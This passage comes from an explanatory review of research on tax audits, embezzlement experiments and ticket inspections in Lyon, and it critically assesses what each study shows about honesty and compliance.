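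On this account, people stay honest because they are still being watched. Their fear of being caught is realistic, since the authority can now catch them more easily, and their motives need not have changed. If the audit had made them value honesty for its own sake, they should have kept declaring their self-employment income too.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it appears. People with different kinds of income may differ in other ways, so Advani and colleagues also compared pairs of income sources for the same people. The less stable source declined faster in eight of the ten pairs. They calculate that this would happen by chance 5.5 percent of the time, but the pairs are not independent, because they are all combinations of the same five kinds of income. If the five had declined in a random order, at least eight pairs would have matched the prediction about 12 percent of the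 time.

Some of the fading could also happen without renewed evasion. A person who begins to declare volatile income, such as freelance earnings, after an audit will stop declaring it if the work ends.

Fear may not be needed to explain the lasting increase in reported pension income either. In an overview of research on audits, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) include people's uncertainty about how much tax they owe among the reasons an audit might change behaviour. Someone who had misunderstood how to report a pension would do it correctly once an auditor explained the rule, and would have no reason to repeat the mistake.

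### Who responded to the audits

Advani and colleagues then compared people who had already been audited with people who would later be audited and get the same result. Those with correct returns did not change what they reported. Even four years after the audit, those with errors were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to report more tax than they had before it. They responded whether or not they had paid a penalty.

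Advani and colleagues take this as further support for the information account, because the authority learns something new only when it finds an error. But it is not strong evidence against fear of another audit as an explanation, since people who already declare everything have nothing more to declare, even if they are afraid.

The result is more useful as evidence on the bomb-crater effect, since honest taxpayers could have started to evade and apparently did not. This conflicts with Gemmell and Ratto (2012), who report in *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits* that UK taxpayers complied less after a random audit had found them compliant. Advani and colleagues object that Gemmell and Ratto compared these taxpayers with a control group of both honest and dishonest people, so the two groups would have differed even without audits.

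### Compliance after tax institutions change

The UK study measured the effects of audits, not of changes in the rules. In *On the path dependence of tax compliance*, Bruttel and Friehe (2010) changed either the chance of an audit or the fine during a laboratory experiment, and compared these participants with others who had faced the new conditions all along. In some cases, past enforcement still affected how much income people declared, but compliance always moved in the direction that the new incentives implied. Each participant decided alone and the taxes funded nothing, so the effect cannot have come from beliefs about other taxpayers. Bruttel and Friehe suggest that people judge new conditions against the old ones.

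Outside the laboratory, the risk of an audit may depend on what other taxpayers do, because a tax office can pursue each evader more closely when there are few. Kamm, Koch and Nikiforakis (2017), in *The ghost of institutions past*, built this dependence into an experiment with 320 students in Berlin. One member of each group of ten played a politician and the others played citizens. Half the group had an income of 60 experimental dollars per period and the other half had 40. Everyone owed 40 percent in tax but could declare as little income as they liked.

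The tax went into a common pot. The politician automatically kept either 5 or 45 percent of it, and the experimenter multiplied the rest by 2.5 and divided it equally. The chance of an audit was the group's total tax payments divided by 360, so it ranged from zero when nobody paid to 56 percent when everybody did. Anyone caught paid twice the tax they had evaded.

These rules make both honesty and evasion stable. Take a citizen with the higher income, who owes 24 dollars. When the politician keeps 5 percent, paying returns 5.70 dollars to the citizen through the pot, so it costs 18.30 on balance. If the nine others pay everything they owe, the expected fine for evading completely is

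(176/360) × 48 = 23.5 dollars

and paying is cheaper. If the others pay less than 78 percent of what they owe, the expected fine falls below 18.30 dollars and evading is cheaper. When the politician keeps 45 percent, the others have to pay at least 88 percent. For citizens with the lower income, the two thresholds are 75 and 84 percent.

Each group played 15 periods under low or high embezzlement, then 15 more under the same or the other level. Eight groups played each of the four combinations. In the first 15 periods, people declared 75 percent of their income under low embezzlement and 48 percent under high.

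When embezzlement then dropped from 45 to 5 percent, compliance rose by about 10 percentage points but soon fell back. In the last five periods, it did not differ significantly from its level before the reform (p = 0.89) or from compliance in groups whose politician still took 45 percent (p = 0.75). It was significantly lower than in groups where embezzlement had been low throughout (p = 0.02).

When embezzlement rose instead, compliance fell by about 20 points. It stayed somewhat higher than in groups that had always had high embezzlement, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), so a history of low embezzlement gave compliance modest protection at most.

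To learn what participants expected of each other, Kamm and colleagues recorded the numbers that participants typed into an on-screen calculator when working out their earnings. They did not ask directly because they feared that doing so would influence participants' choices.

| Change in period 16 | Expected compliance, period 1 | Period 15 | Period 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embezzlement falls | 54.1% | 42.7% | 45.9% |
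| Embezzlement rises | 65.2% | 63.2% | 66.3% |

Only 21 to 28 of the 80 participants in each treatment used the calculator around the time of the change, but the expectations of those who did hardly moved. These stable expectations, together with the thresholds, explain why the two changes had different effects. After the improvement, participants expected the others to declare about 46 percent, far below the 75 to 78 percent that would have made honesty profitable for a citizen. After the deterioration, they still expected about 66 percent, but the threshold had risen. Some groups with high compliance had been close to or above the old threshold and were now below the new one, so their selfish members gained by evading.

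After period 30, everyone voted on whether the group should pay its taxes in full and saw how many members agreed. In the groups with a bad history and a reformed institution, compliance rose by 27 points. It stayed high enough that, in the final periods, it no longer differed significantly from compliance in groups that had never had a bad institution. In groups where embezzlement was still high, the increase did not last. The vote did not change payoffs, so it probably worked by changing what people expected of each other. In the later version of the article, Koch, Kamm and Nikiforakis again attribute the influence of past institutions to expectations.

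The experiment changed embezzlement but kept the fines and the audit rule the same, so it did not test the effect of withdrawing sanctions. It does show that compliance can sustain the monitoring that supports it. Under the audit rule, the chance of an audit would be about 42 percent when compliance is 75 percent, and about 27 percent when compliance is 48 percent. Any benefit that remained after the institution got worse may therefore have come from a higher risk of being caught.

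### Ticket inspections and a banknote in Lyon

Testing people where there are no inspectors avoids this problem. Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval (2021), in *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty*, observed 708 passengers on buses and trams in Lyon, none of whom knew about the study. An assistant noted who validated a ticket or pass on boarding. When a passenger got off, an actor walking behind them pretended to find a 5-euro note and asked whether they had lost it. The researchers counted taking the note as dishonest.

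The table shows the share of passengers who took it when no assistant was openly watching.

| Passenger | No inspection | After an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Had validated a ticket or pass | 32.1% | 51.0% |
| Had not | 52.9% | 67.0% |

Fare dodgers were more likely than paying passengers to take the note, so people who were dishonest on the tram were also more likely to be dishonest on the street. But both groups took it more often after an inspection, by 14 percentage points among fare dodgers (p = 0.028) and 19 among paying passengers (p = 0.003). Continued fear of inspectors cannot explain this increase, because it would either have no effect on the street or make people more careful there.

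The wish to recover a fine cannot explain the increase among paying passengers, but it may have played a part among fare dodgers. Of the dodgers who paid their fine on the spot, 73 percent took the note, compared with 63 percent of those who did not pay on the spot. With only 93 people in the comparison, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Galeotti and colleagues think that inspections changed the descriptive norm, meaning passengers' beliefs about what most people do. Passengers who meet a large team of inspectors may infer that cheating is widespread, which makes a little dishonesty of their own seem less serious. The researchers estimate that paying passengers were more likely to take the note after meeting 6 to 10 inspectors than after meeting 2 to 5, and more likely still after meeting more than 10. Fare dodgers reacted less to the size of the team, perhaps because they already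 thought that many people cheated.

The estimates for team size are not very reliable. With all the control variables included, the difference between the largest and smallest teams is 109 percentage points among paying passengers, which is impossible. The researchers' other evidence does not support their explanation either. In a survey of 160 paying passengers several weeks later, those who had just met inspectors thought that 29 percent of passengers travelled without a valid ticket, compared with 31 percent among the rest. In a separate laboratory experiment, inspections had no clear effect on whether people thought it acceptable to claim a banknote that somebody else had found.

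Paying passengers also seem to have overestimated how many others cheat. The transport company estimates that about one trip in seven is irregular, half the share these passengers guessed. An inspection that showed them the true share should therefore have made them less pessimistic. Galeotti and colleagues suggest that people may pay attention to what others do only when they are tempted themselves, which the survey could not capture. They also leave open whether inspections put people in a bad mood. Passengers in the survey were slightly less happy and more nervous after an inspection, but the differences were not significant.

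### What a quasi-experiment can establish

The study in Lyon is a quasi-experiment because the transport company, not the researchers, decided which passengers met inspectors. Inspections were more common in the centre, on certain lines and in the early afternoon. If people in those places and at those times were already less honest, the inspections would appear to have made them less honest.

Galeotti and colleagues reduced this risk in several ways. They compared the inspections they observed with the company's plans and found no sign that their own search for inspectors had distorted the sample. When they adjusted for time, area, line and passenger characteristics such as apparent age and wealth, the effect on paying passengers fell from 19 to 15 points and remained significant. Matching inspected passengers with uninspected ones who had travelled in similar conditions gave much the same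 result, though neither method can remove differences that nobody recorded.

Fare dodgers who spot the inspectors in time can get off and then count as uninspected, so the inspected group may contain fewer alert people. This also weakens the comparison among fare dodgers, but it hardly affects the one among paying passengers, who have no reason to avoid an inspection.

The result also seems to conflict with the experiments in which people were more generous to strangers after enforced cooperation. In those experiments, participants had seen others cooperate while the rule applied, whereas passengers in Lyon may have watched inspectors catch people who had not paid. The comparison groups also differ, because every passenger in Lyon travelled under the same threat of a fine and an inspection only made that threat visible. The study therefore does not show whether people in a city without inspectors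 would be more or less honest. The researchers did not follow anyone beyond the street, so the effect may have lasted only minutes, and they did not observe whether inspected passengers paid for their next trip.
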